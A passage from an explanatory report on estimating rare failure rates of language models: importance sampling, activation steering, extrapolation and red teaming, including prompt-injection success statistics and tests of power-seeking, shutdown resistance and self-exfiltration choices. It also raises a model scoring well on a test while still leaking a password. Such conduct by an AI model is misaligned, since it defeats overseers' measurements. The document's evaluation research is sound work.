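3. For each blank, compute how often each value appears among the failures, giving each failure the weight P/Q.
4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those frequencies, and return to step 2 until there have been ten rounds.
5. Mix in 10%, 30% or 50% of the original distribution and compute the weighted estimate.

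The method's name comes from the criterion behind step 3. The weighted frequencies minimise an estimate of the mismatch between the proposal and the ideal proposal. This mismatch is measured by a quantity closely related to cross-entropy. The method suits these problems because failures cluster on a few values, such as the fraction 2/7 in the juggling problem.

The researchers measured the saving by dividing the number of problems a random test would need by the number their method needed to get a 99% confidence interval of the same width. The largest saving, 156-fold, was an outlier, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit, with 16 answers per vote. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the largest votes and 10% of the original distribution mixed in, the next largest saving was 17-fold and the median was 4.6-fold. There was no saving on a popcorn problem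 that the same Gemini model failed 2.59% of the time.

A single pair of values explains the 156-fold case. Practically all the remaining failures must share that pair, because the study's measure of concentration is at its maximum for both of the main numbers in the fruit problem. The sample outputs suggest the pair is 35 and 43, which the model has to multiply. Only 1 problem in 540 contains it, and the model fails about half of those problems. With 4 answers per vote, failures on the same template were more scattered and the saving was only 6%.

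The failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614% mentioned earlier come from this method. They are for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a problem about fish, with 16 answers per vote. The 99% intervals extend only about 0.002 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference. But these are failure rates for majority votes, and the size of the vote can change the ranking:

| Answers per vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
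|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.150% | 0.274% |
| 8 | 0.090% | 0.072% |
| 16 | 0.061% | 0.033% |

Gemini fails more often than Qwen with 4 answers per vote, but about half as often with 16. The 16-answer figures therefore don't show which model is more reliable for someone who asks each question once. The researchers expect the method to save less without voting, because single answers fail less consistently.

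The savings are probably somewhat optimistic for new tests. The researchers had already stored many answers to every problem and simulated their tests by resampling from them. This let them check which settings gave intervals that contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and they reported savings only for those settings. A team that didn't know the true rate couldn't make this check. The researchers also counted each vote as one run, even when it combined 16 answers.

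A bigger limitation is that the method can't learn anything until it finds a failure. If the true rate is 0.001%, a first round of 10,000 random problems has about a 90% chance of containing no failures, and ten such rounds have a 37% chance. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures in about 100,000 problems, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis of savings. They give an upper bound of 0.00053% for these cases. That would be right for a million independent votes, but the votes came from stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so the real bound is probably looser.

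The method also needs a known input space, but no formula gives the probability that a user will dictate a particular sentence in a particular kitchen. The dictation team could instead treat a pool of a million recorded clips as the whole distribution, giving each clip a probability of one in a million. The program could then learn which recorded features to favour, such as length or an assistant's name. The result would describe the pool and apply to future use only as far as the pool resembles that use.

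### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling also works on outputs, where it estimates p(x) for a fixed input x. Angell and colleagues sample replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often. If the altered model writes a certain harmful reply once in 100 samples and the original would write it once in a million, the reply gets a weight of 1/10,000. Both probabilities are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities.

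The researchers make the altered model by *activation steering*, which needs no further training. They record the original model's internal activations on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, average each set, and add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the activations while the model writes. Steering too weakly produces few harmful replies, while steering too strongly produces harmful replies that the original would almost never write, so they carry almost no weight in the estimate.

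Two adjustments keep the steered model close to the original. One blends the two models' probabilities at each token. The other uses the steered model for only the beginning of the reply, then switches to the original. The researchers chose the steering strength, blending ratio and switching point with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the harmful requests, and kept the same settings for all of them.

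Blending at each token guarantees that the proposal can produce every reply the original could, but it limits the weights much less than mixing whole replies would. With an equal blend, the original's probability for a token is at most twice the proposal's, so over 100 tokens the ratio could reach 2^100. If the steered model is used for only the first ten tokens, the ratio can't exceed 2^10, or 1,024, so much of the estimate's stability comes from handing over to the original early.

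Estimates from 1,000 steered samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones across 313 harmful requests and five open models. The researchers report that steering required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made things up, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer fault.

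These comparisons test the method only where ordinary sampling can find failures. The researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, and finding none in that many samples gives little information about probabilities below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one for Phi-4 of 5 in a trillion, which no ordinary test could check. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is zero, although one rewording has an estimated probability of 14%. The high estimates for rewordings are better supported, because ordinary sampling of the most harmful ones gave similar results.

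A steered model can miss a kind of failure, just as a biased choice of clips can. Suppose the dictation team steers its system with examples in which an answer *replaces* the question, but the original system more often writes the question correctly and adds the answer underneath. If the steered version rarely does that, the estimate will usually be too low. Grading errors can also distort the estimate, because a typical reply wrongly marked as a failure can carry a weight of about 1 or more, enough to outweigh many real failures with tiny weights. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial systems seldom have.

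### Pushing completions towards an extreme

Dorman and colleagues leave the model unchanged and bias the choice among its outputs. Their framework, published in February 2026, requires a score φ that measures how extreme an output is. It then samples from a *tilted* distribution:

p_b(output) = e^(bφ) × p(output) / Z(b)

Here p(output) is the model's own probability, b sets the strength of the bias, and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers can't sample from this distribution directly, so they use a random walk. They cut an existing completion at a random point and have the model generate a new ending. If the new text has a more extreme score, they generally keep it. Otherwise, they keep it with a probability that falls as the score drops. They raise the strength of the bias in ten stages, then combine the samples from all stages with ordinary samples to recover the original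 distribution. This calculation also estimates the values of Z(b).

They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is hard to read, as scored by a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. With roughly 400 million generated tokens for each method, the random walk reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. The most extreme texts were often not sophisticated prose. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which the formula counts as a very long word but a test for hard vocabulary would have missed.

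The error bars in the far tail should be read with caution. The researchers discarded the first tenth of each walk and any stage at which separate walks disagreed too much. They also compared the full results with results from half as many steps. Some tail estimates changed by almost their own size, and the researchers conclude only that these are likely to have the right order of magnitude. If every walk missed the same kind of rare text, the walks could still agree, but the estimate would leave that text out.

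The basic method needs only completions, so outside testers could use it without the weights if the provider lets them supply the start of a reply. Finding a suitable score is harder. Readability changes gradually, so the walk can move towards extreme values in small steps. An ordinary safety label is 0 for nearly every output and can't guide the walk, so testers would need a graded score that rises as an output gets closer to failure. For dictation, this could be how much the transcript differs from a rough one made by a simpler recogniser.

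### Comparing methods on small transformers

Wu and Hilton made the first systematic comparison of methods for estimating such low probabilities in language models. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and asked how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

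To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times, so even the "true" values are rough at the low end. Each method under test had a budget of about 65,000 runs, with which random sampling would almost always find nothing. There were four methods:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* works out which input tokens tend to raise the target's score and makes them more common, treating each position separately.
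- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* changes one input token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* splits the model's internal state on each sampled input into two parts. It recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target.
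- *Gaussian Logit Difference* fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads the probability off its tail.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Gaussian Logit Difference came last and was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The gradient method also had a large lead on Spanish words, while the random walk was better on strings of hexadecimal characters.

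This ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returned zero because none of the inputs it sampled produced the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that fitting the formula requires true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. It proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be set to penalize underestimates more or less severely.

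The same paper tests a method called *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million. At each stage the program discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The method works on the model's internal states rather than on text, so it can move towards the target in small steps.

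When the penalty treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is useful for a safety audit, but it doesn't make the estimate an upper bound. A weakness of splitting is that it samples from a fitted model of the internal states, and this model may not match the real states.

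Importance sampling can only count failures that it finds. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) summary of a study Wu and Hilton did there, gives an extreme example. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a number designed to be impossible to reverse. Searching for an input that produces a chosen hash is hopeless, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC is therefore more interested in methods that use the model's internal states, even though they ranked below importance sampling. It also says that more advanced samplers might have done better than the two it tested.

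All these results concern single tokens and inputs made of independently drawn tokens. A developer worried about one token could block it. Failures in deployed systems usually involve whole outputs and realistic inputs, and the ranking may not hold for those failures.

### Lower bounds from the tree of outputs

Nazeri and colleagues add up exact probabilities from the model, rather than estimating a probability from random samples as the previous methods do. For a fixed prompt, all possible outputs form a tree in which each branch is a choice of next token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. If the text up to that point is a failure whatever follows, the full probability of reaching that point counts towards p(x).

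Suppose the dictation system, given one clip of "What time does the pharmacy close?", starts its transcript with "It" with probability 0.2%, and then continues with "closes" 60% of the time. Any transcript that begins "It closes" is wrong, so this branch contributes 0.2% × 60% = 0.12% to p(x). If a second failing branch, "Six o'clock", contributes 0.04%, then p(x) is at least 0.16%, because no transcript can begin in both ways. Finding more failing branches can only raise this total, so it never overstates p(x), however badly the developers chose which branches to explore. Unlike a lower bound from random samples, it has no 5% chance of being wrong, but it still depends on the grader and applies only to this clip and these sampling settings.

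The tree is too large to explore fully, so the researchers' program extends the branches that are both fairly likely and close to harmful text in the model's internal states. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it usually found a lower bound above zero where ordinary sampling found no failures. In one test, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model consistently wrote text that counted as harmful. In the main tests, the grader only checked for words on a short list, so a warning that mentioned one of those words would also have counted as harmful.

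Most of the lower bounds were tiny. One for Llama 3.2 3B was about 6 in 10 million, while the Clopper-Pearson upper bound from random samples was 4.9%. One for Phi-4 was about 2 in 100 trillion, while the upper bound was 26.4%. The upper bounds are high because a budget of 1,000 tokens allows only a few complete outputs, about 12 for Phi-4. These results prove that failure is possible, but the true probability could be almost anywhere between the two bounds.

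An upper bound on the failure rate requires adding up the probabilities of harmless outputs and subtracting the total from 1. Adding up the harmful branches isn't enough, because the unexplored branches may contain more failures. Counting harmless outputs is impractical for long, free-form replies, because a program would have to find and grade an enormous number of them before the bound fell much below 100%. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the output made of those tokens has a probability of only 0.003% after 100 steps.

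Dictation is an exception because each clip has few correct transcripts and they are short. If the system gives the correct transcript of the pharmacy question a probability of 99.5%, all other possible outputs for that clip total 0.5%. Together with the two failing branches, this puts p(x) between 0.16% and 0.5% without any random runs. The upper limit includes harmless variants and misheard words as well as answers, so the true value may be much lower. The developers could compute this limit for every clip in a random test and learn more from each clip than they would from a single transcript. They would still learn nothing about a rare kind of question that the test did not include.

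## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Importance sampling works only if it produces some failures to count. When failures are too rare for that, developers can measure a related quantity, fit a trend to it, and extrapolate to the range they can't test. Some researchers extrapolate across inputs, using a test of a thousand inputs to predict the worst result among millions. Others extrapolate across models, from a less safe version that fails often to a fixed version that hardly ever fails. Both approaches give point estimates, not upper bounds, and both assume that the trend holds in the untested range.

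### Forecasting the worst input

A test of 1,000 clips with no failures gives 1,000 identical results, but the values of p(x) behind them may range from one in a billion to one in twenty. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these differences to forecast the largest p(x) in a much bigger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw m inputs at random and measure p(x) for each.
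2. Convert each p(x) into a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n inputs, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability. (The paper prints log n − b here, apparently a slip of sign.)

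The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves. In one, the Gumbel family, log S approaches a straight line as the scores rise. Jones and colleagues argue that their scores should belong to this family, by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, but they don't prove it.

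Suppose the dictation team measures p(x) on 1,000 random clips by adding the probabilities of the most likely answers to each question. On the fitted line, 1 clip in 100 has a p(x) of at least 1 in a million, and 1 clip in 1,000 has a p(x) of at least 1 in 10,000. Then a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.52. For 100,000 clips, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −1.41 and the forecast p(x) is 1.7%.

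If we write each probability as a power of ten, every tenfold increase in the number of clips shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, which here is a third (from 6 to 4).

| Number of clips | p(x) of the worst clip | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 10^−1.78 |
| 1 million | 6.5% | 10^−1.19 |
| 10 million | 16% | 10^−0.79 |

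No clip in the test had more than a small chance of failing, yet the worst clip on an ordinary day is forecast to get an answer about one time in six. The same line can also predict the share of clips whose p(x) exceeds a given value, or the aggregate risk. To compute the aggregate risk, the researchers draw many values of p(x) from the measured and forecast distribution.

### How accurate the forecasts were

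The main tests concerned misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts designed to extract a particular fact. They then measured the probability that each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models) would reply with a fixed sentence containing that fact. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared each forecast with the actual value.

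The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error over all the tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast within a factor of ten had been off by the full factor, the other 28% would have to be off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Errors this large are possible because some of the true values were as low as 10^−40, where a large relative error has no practical importance.

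The researchers also fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Typical inputs seem to be a poor guide to extreme ones. Wu and Hilton's comparison also suggests this, since the method that estimated probabilities from a fitted bell curve came last.

A model can reveal a fact in many ways besides one fixed sentence, so in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but this task was easier because sampling at this scale can't measure probabilities much below 1 in 500, and the largest probabilities were often well above that.

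They also tested multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast of the largest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast was off by 0.14 and the bell curve by 0.18. When they averaged or otherwise combined the results of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

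These forecasts of the worst case covered deployments between 10 and 900 times as large as the test, which the paper describes as up to three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 clips to a day's 10 million is four orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. The extra distance is small, but that doesn't show that the line stays straight over it. They also drew the test and deployment inputs from the same distribution, so the results don't cover users who change their behaviour.

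### Where the straight line fails

An outside test of the same method gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a forecast from a test of 250 prompts to a deployment of 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that set to illustrate a large error, but the deployment was only about eight times as large as the test.

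One analysis attributes part of the forecast error to noise, since the ten highest scores in a test vary by chance even when the true tail is perfectly straight. With the usual way of fitting the line, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which probably helps explain why only 34% of the original misuse forecasts were underestimates. Another part comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line and too high if they level off.

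The remaining part is the most dangerous, and it arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss. Suppose 1 clip in 10,000 has a television voice reading out a quiz question, and the dictation system answers half of those. A test of 1,000 clips has a 90% chance of including none of them. The other clips would still give the neat line in the table, with a forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 clips. But those 100,000 clips would include about ten with a p(x) of 50%. The test scores wouldn't reveal the mistake, and measuring p(x) more precisely for the same 1,000 clips wouldn't help.

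A known difference between the test and deployment causes similar trouble. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a game in which users try to get a model to reveal a password. When they used only the mildest family of prompts to forecast results on the others, the squared error was about 4.5 times as large as when the test and deployment prompts came from the same mix.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its tail fits the forecast. The training repeatedly splits a large collection of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and penalises the difference between the forecast and the actual worst cases. This cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A gentler version, meant to leave the model almost unchanged, cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets. The method is attractive for a fix that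 developers will have to check many times, but they must score large sets of prompts during training, including the rare kinds. The model may also learn to score well without becoming safer. For example, a model scored only on the first word of its reply could leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies per model, and found that the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password 388 times and the trained one never did.

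### Making a failure common by reversing the fix

The other kind of extrapolation keeps the input fixed and changes the model. Developers who have fixed a fault usually still have the old version, and the difference between the two versions contains information about what the fix suppressed. At each step of a reply, both versions assign a probability to every possible next token. A program can combine them as follows:

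log p_α(token) = log p_old(token) + α × [log p_old(token) − log p_fixed(token)] − log Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fixed model, and setting it to 0 gives the old one. Values in between blend the two, and values above 0 exaggerate whatever the old model did more often than the fixed one.

This technique began as a way to find bad behaviour. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) applied it in the other direction, exaggerating the changes that training had made. After training on medical advice of which 5% was bad, a small Llama model gave a harmful reply to an unrelated question about once in 10,000 samples, and once in 30 when the changes were amplified. Goodfire warns that the amplified rate overstates how common a behaviour is, so the technique can't measure prevalence by itself.

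Recovering the real rate requires knowing how the failure rate depends on α. In a simplified case, the dictation system has only two options for the first token of a transcript: "What", which leads to a correct transcript, and "It", which leads to an answer. The old version chooses "It" 1 time in 10,000 and the fixed version 1 time in a million. The odds of failure then rise a hundredfold with each step in α, reaching about 1 in 100 at α = 1 and even odds at α = 2. While failures are fairly rare, the logarithm of the failure rate is almost exactly linear in α. The line bends as the rate approaches 100%, because the rate can't go any higher.

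*Logit-path extrapolation* estimates a model's failure rate by blending the model with a less safe variant. It grades a batch of outputs at each of several blends where failures are common, fits a line to the logarithm of the failure rate, and extends the line to the original model. Researchers have observed this straight-line relationship in experiments, but no theorem guarantees that the whole line is straight, because a failure in a real reply can take many forms and involve many tokens.

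Reichherzer and colleagues tried a fit of this kind on their code for comparing secret tokens. They measured the failure rate at four values of α from 3.0 to 4.5, using 4,096 rollouts, about 87 times fewer than their direct measurements needed. When they extended the line down to the original and fine-tuned models, its estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts. The researchers attribute part of the close match to luck, because they had picked the range of α by eye and the line stopped fitting just two steps above it.

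### Estimating the slope from a single batch

Their improved method, ALE (amplify, locate, estimate), replaces the four graded batches with one. To choose the value of α for that batch, the program first samples outputs at many values without grading them. At each value it measures the *KL divergence* from the old model, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the sampled outputs have become. If the old model fails once in 100,000 runs and the amplified one fails every time, that change alone gives a divergence of log(100,000), or about 11.5. The divergence therefore tends to level off as failures become nearly universal. The program uses this to estimate the shape of the failure curve, then finds a straight stretch and picks its upper end. In the token example, the program sampled 128 ungraded rollouts at each value and picked α = 4.5, the end of the range that the researchers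 had chosen by eye.

They then graded 1,024 new rollouts at that setting and found 124 failures, a rate of 12%. A line also needs a slope, and the program gets it from the failures themselves. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so its percentage growth is the average of their growth rates, with more weight on the outputs that occur more often. The sampled failures already occur in those proportions. The program can therefore calculate how fast the probability of each sampled failure rises with α, and take a plain average:

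slope of log P(α) = average over sampled failures of the slope of log p_α(output)

Each term comes from token probabilities that both models computed during sampling, so it requires no more rollouts.

The simplified dictation example shows why the choice of α matters. The true failure rate of the fixed version is 1 in a million. If the team knew the rate and slope at one setting exactly, it would get these estimates:

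| α of the graded batch | Failure rate there | Estimate for the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | 2.6 in a million |
| 2 | 50% | 500 in a million |

A batch with more failures gives a more precise slope, but near saturation that slope comes from the wrong part of the curve for extrapolating to rare failures. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the batch one unit of α above the chosen setting, only 6 of the 35 estimates in one run were within a factor of three of the direct count.

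### How well the estimates matched direct counts

The main evaluation covers 41 failure rates of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and their less-trained counterparts, with the lowest around 1 in 100,000. Twenty-nine concern short expressions, such as the token comparison, and 12 concern whole functions from a coding benchmark. Each estimate used about 1,000 graded rollouts and a usually larger ungraded scan. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a separate direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. With the same amount of grading, fitting a line through four batches gave a typical error of a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.35 for the single batch.

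A factor of three is a reasonable standard because the direct counts are uncertain too. Some are based on only five failures, for which the 95% interval runs from about a third of the observed rate to 2.3 times that rate. The selection of cases is a bigger concern. The 41 cases include only rates for which direct sampling found at least five failures, so the results don't show how well the method works below about 1 in 100,000, where developers would need it most. The cases also cover only one base model, and several come from the same fine-tuning runs, so they aren't 41 independent successes.

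The method also gives no estimate in some cases. One of its rules excludes any batch in which more than half the rollouts fail, and this ruled out one pair of models, where 698 of the 1,024 amplified rollouts were failures. Without the rule, the method would have overestimated the two models' failure rates by factors of 11 and 71. The rule is sensible, given the dictation table, but the researchers added it after obtaining the direct count for one of those models, so new cases would be a better test of it.

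### How errors grow with distance

If the estimated slope is wrong by e, extrapolating over a distance Δ in α makes the final estimate wrong by a factor of exp(eΔ). If the true slope also changes by C per unit of α, the error can grow by a further factor of up to exp(CΔ²/2). The table assumes e = 0.2 and C = 0.1, with both errors in the same direction.

| Distance in α | Factor from slope error | Factor from bend | Both together |
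|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 150 | 1,100 |

The distance from the amplified batch to the fine-tuned model in the token example is 5.5. An error in slope that would hardly matter close to the batch becomes a factor of three there, and a slight bend does more damage still. (A unit of α is a larger change for some fine-tunes than for others, so the distances can't be compared between systems.)

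Collecting four times as many failures would halve the typical slope error, but the bend would remain. Developers can use the sampled failures to estimate the bend at the batch, but not over the rest of the path. If they could prove a limit on C for the whole path, they could turn the extrapolated rate into an upper confidence bound. Without that limit, an error bar around the extrapolated rate reflects only sampling error and can be far too narrow.

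### When the remaining failure has a different cause

Even if the trend doesn't bend, the estimate can be wrong because an amplified model, like a steered one, can miss a kind of failure. Suppose that on a given clip, the fixed dictation system replaces a question with its answer 1 time in a million and adds the answer underneath the question 10 times in a million. If the fix suppressed only the replacements, reversing it makes only replacements more common. Even a perfect extrapolation would then give a failure rate of 1 in a million, when the true total is 11 in a million.

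This is to be expected when a fix works. Training removes the failures that resemble the training examples, so the failures that remain are more likely to be ones it didn't affect. Reversing the training therefore does little to expose them.

Reichherzer and colleagues found something like this in a task to convert a data file safely. The less-trained model failed mainly by loading the file with a function that can run malicious code. In two later versions, every directly counted failure used the safe function but mishandled the resulting error, which failed the benchmark's test but didn't show that the code was dangerous. For one version, with 8 failures in 100,000 rollouts, the extrapolated rate was about an eighth of the directly counted rate. For the other, with 5 failures in 50,000, the extrapolated rate was close, at 0.86 times the counted rate. But none of those five failing programs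 appeared among the amplified failures, so the agreement may be partly accidental.

Reweighting the same batch by importance sampling gives a second estimate that doesn't assume a straight line. It was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified failures covered nearly all the real ones. But on another coding task, where the amplified model wrote none of the failing programs in the direct count, the reweighted estimate was almost 80 times too low, while the extrapolated one was 1.3 times too high. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have missed the same failure.

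### What access each method needs

A forecast across inputs needs a random sample of inputs from the deployment distribution and a value of p(x) for each one. An outside tester can estimate p(x) by repeated sampling alone, but this takes many rollouts when p(x) is small. If the failure is a known sentence or word, using token probabilities takes far less compute. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate p(x) for 7,725 wordings of harmful requests. Their measurements on 30% of the wordings predicted the highest risks among the other 70% well, though this extrapolates by only a little more than a factor of two.

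Extrapolation across models requires two versions of a model that use the same tokens and differ in a way that makes the failure more common in one of them. It also requires the full next-token probabilities of both versions at every step. Developers have this access to their own systems, and anyone has it for open models when both versions are public. Outside testers of a commercial model usually don't, because companies seldom release the less safe version. Even with both versions, the dictation team can use ALE as tested to estimate p(x) for only one clip at a time, so it would have to draw clips at random from real use to estimate the average rate.

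## Adversarial search: what failed and successful attacks show

Somebody who wants false text in a meeting transcript will look for an audio clip that produces it rather than pick clips at random. Developers prepare for this by *red teaming*, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. A successful attack proves that a failing input exists, but an unsuccessful search shows only that those searchers didn't find one with the knowledge and time they had.

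### What a single success establishes

An input that fails once has a p(x) above zero, but p(x) may still be tiny. Suppose testers play 10,000 clips to the dictation system once each and get one failure. That clip may fail every time, or every clip may fail 1 time in 10,000. Rerunning the clip can distinguish these cases. If it fails in 8 of 10 new runs, its p(x), and therefore the largest p(x), is at least 49% with 95% confidence. The original failure shouldn't count towards the ten, because it is the reason the testers picked the clip.

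We can infer almost nothing about the average error rate from the successful attack. If users produce such a clip once in a billion questions, it adds at most one billionth to the average, even if the system fails on it every time.

### Why a random-test bound does not cover an attacker

A bound of 0.15% allows thousands of failures a day, and an attacker needs only one clip that makes the system fail repeatedly. The bound also doesn't apply to inputs that ordinary users never produce. For example, a random sample of users' clips would not include the optimised sounds that stopped Qwen2-Audio from translating. A system could have an average failure rate of zero on ordinary clips and still fail every time an attacker plays such a sound.

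An early attempt to train a system to a very low failure rate shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a program continue stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier missed, trained it on those examples, and repeated this with new kinds of attack, which gave them four versions of the classifier to compare.

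On 100,033 random continuations, 2,447 of which contained an injury, three versions each missed two injuries and the fourth missed three. The upper bounds on the share of injuries missed are about 0.26% and 0.32%, so the random test showed no benefit from the extra training. The benefit appeared in how long contractors took to beat the versions. With a tool that suggested word changes, the average time rose from 13 minutes for the first version to 26 minutes for the last. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

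The training therefore made attacks take about twice as long, but at 26 minutes each, one contractor could still produce about 90 in a 40-hour week. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline, such as a death that the text only implied. The researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves, so the 26-minute figure depends on who is attacking.

### How success grows with attempts

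Two systems can both fail on 0.1% of random inputs in different ways. In system A, every prompt fails 0.1% of the time. In system B, one prompt in 1,000 always fails and the others never do.

| Attack | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on a random prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 attempts on one random prompt | 63% | 0.1% |
| One attempt on each of 1,000 random prompts | 63% | 63% |
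| One attempt on the worst prompt | 0.1% | 100% |

An attacker who needs an answer to one particular question gains a lot by repeating it to system A but nothing by repeating it to system B. An attacker who knows which prompt breaks B succeeds immediately. A random test that runs each prompt once can't distinguish the two systems.

Real systems lie between the two. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's prompt injection tests of that older Anthropic model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The gap at 100 attempts suggests, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, that some targets were much harder than others.

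Success rates over a few attempts therefore can't show what a persistent attacker would achieve. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, and Schneier on Security also gives a single-attempt rate of 0.2%. (For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 5.5% and 0.5%.) Two hypothetical explanations fit the Opus 5 figures equally well. In the first, each attempt has a 6% chance of success against 3.3% of targets and no chance against the rest. In the second, each attempt has a 6% chance against 3.1% of targets and a 1 in 10,000 chance against the rest.

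| Attempts | Other targets never fail | Other targets fail 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 3.3% | 64% |

An attacker who sends one email to one victim may get only a few attempts, but a program that plants instructions on thousands of web pages gets far more, so 15 attempts are too few to test that case.

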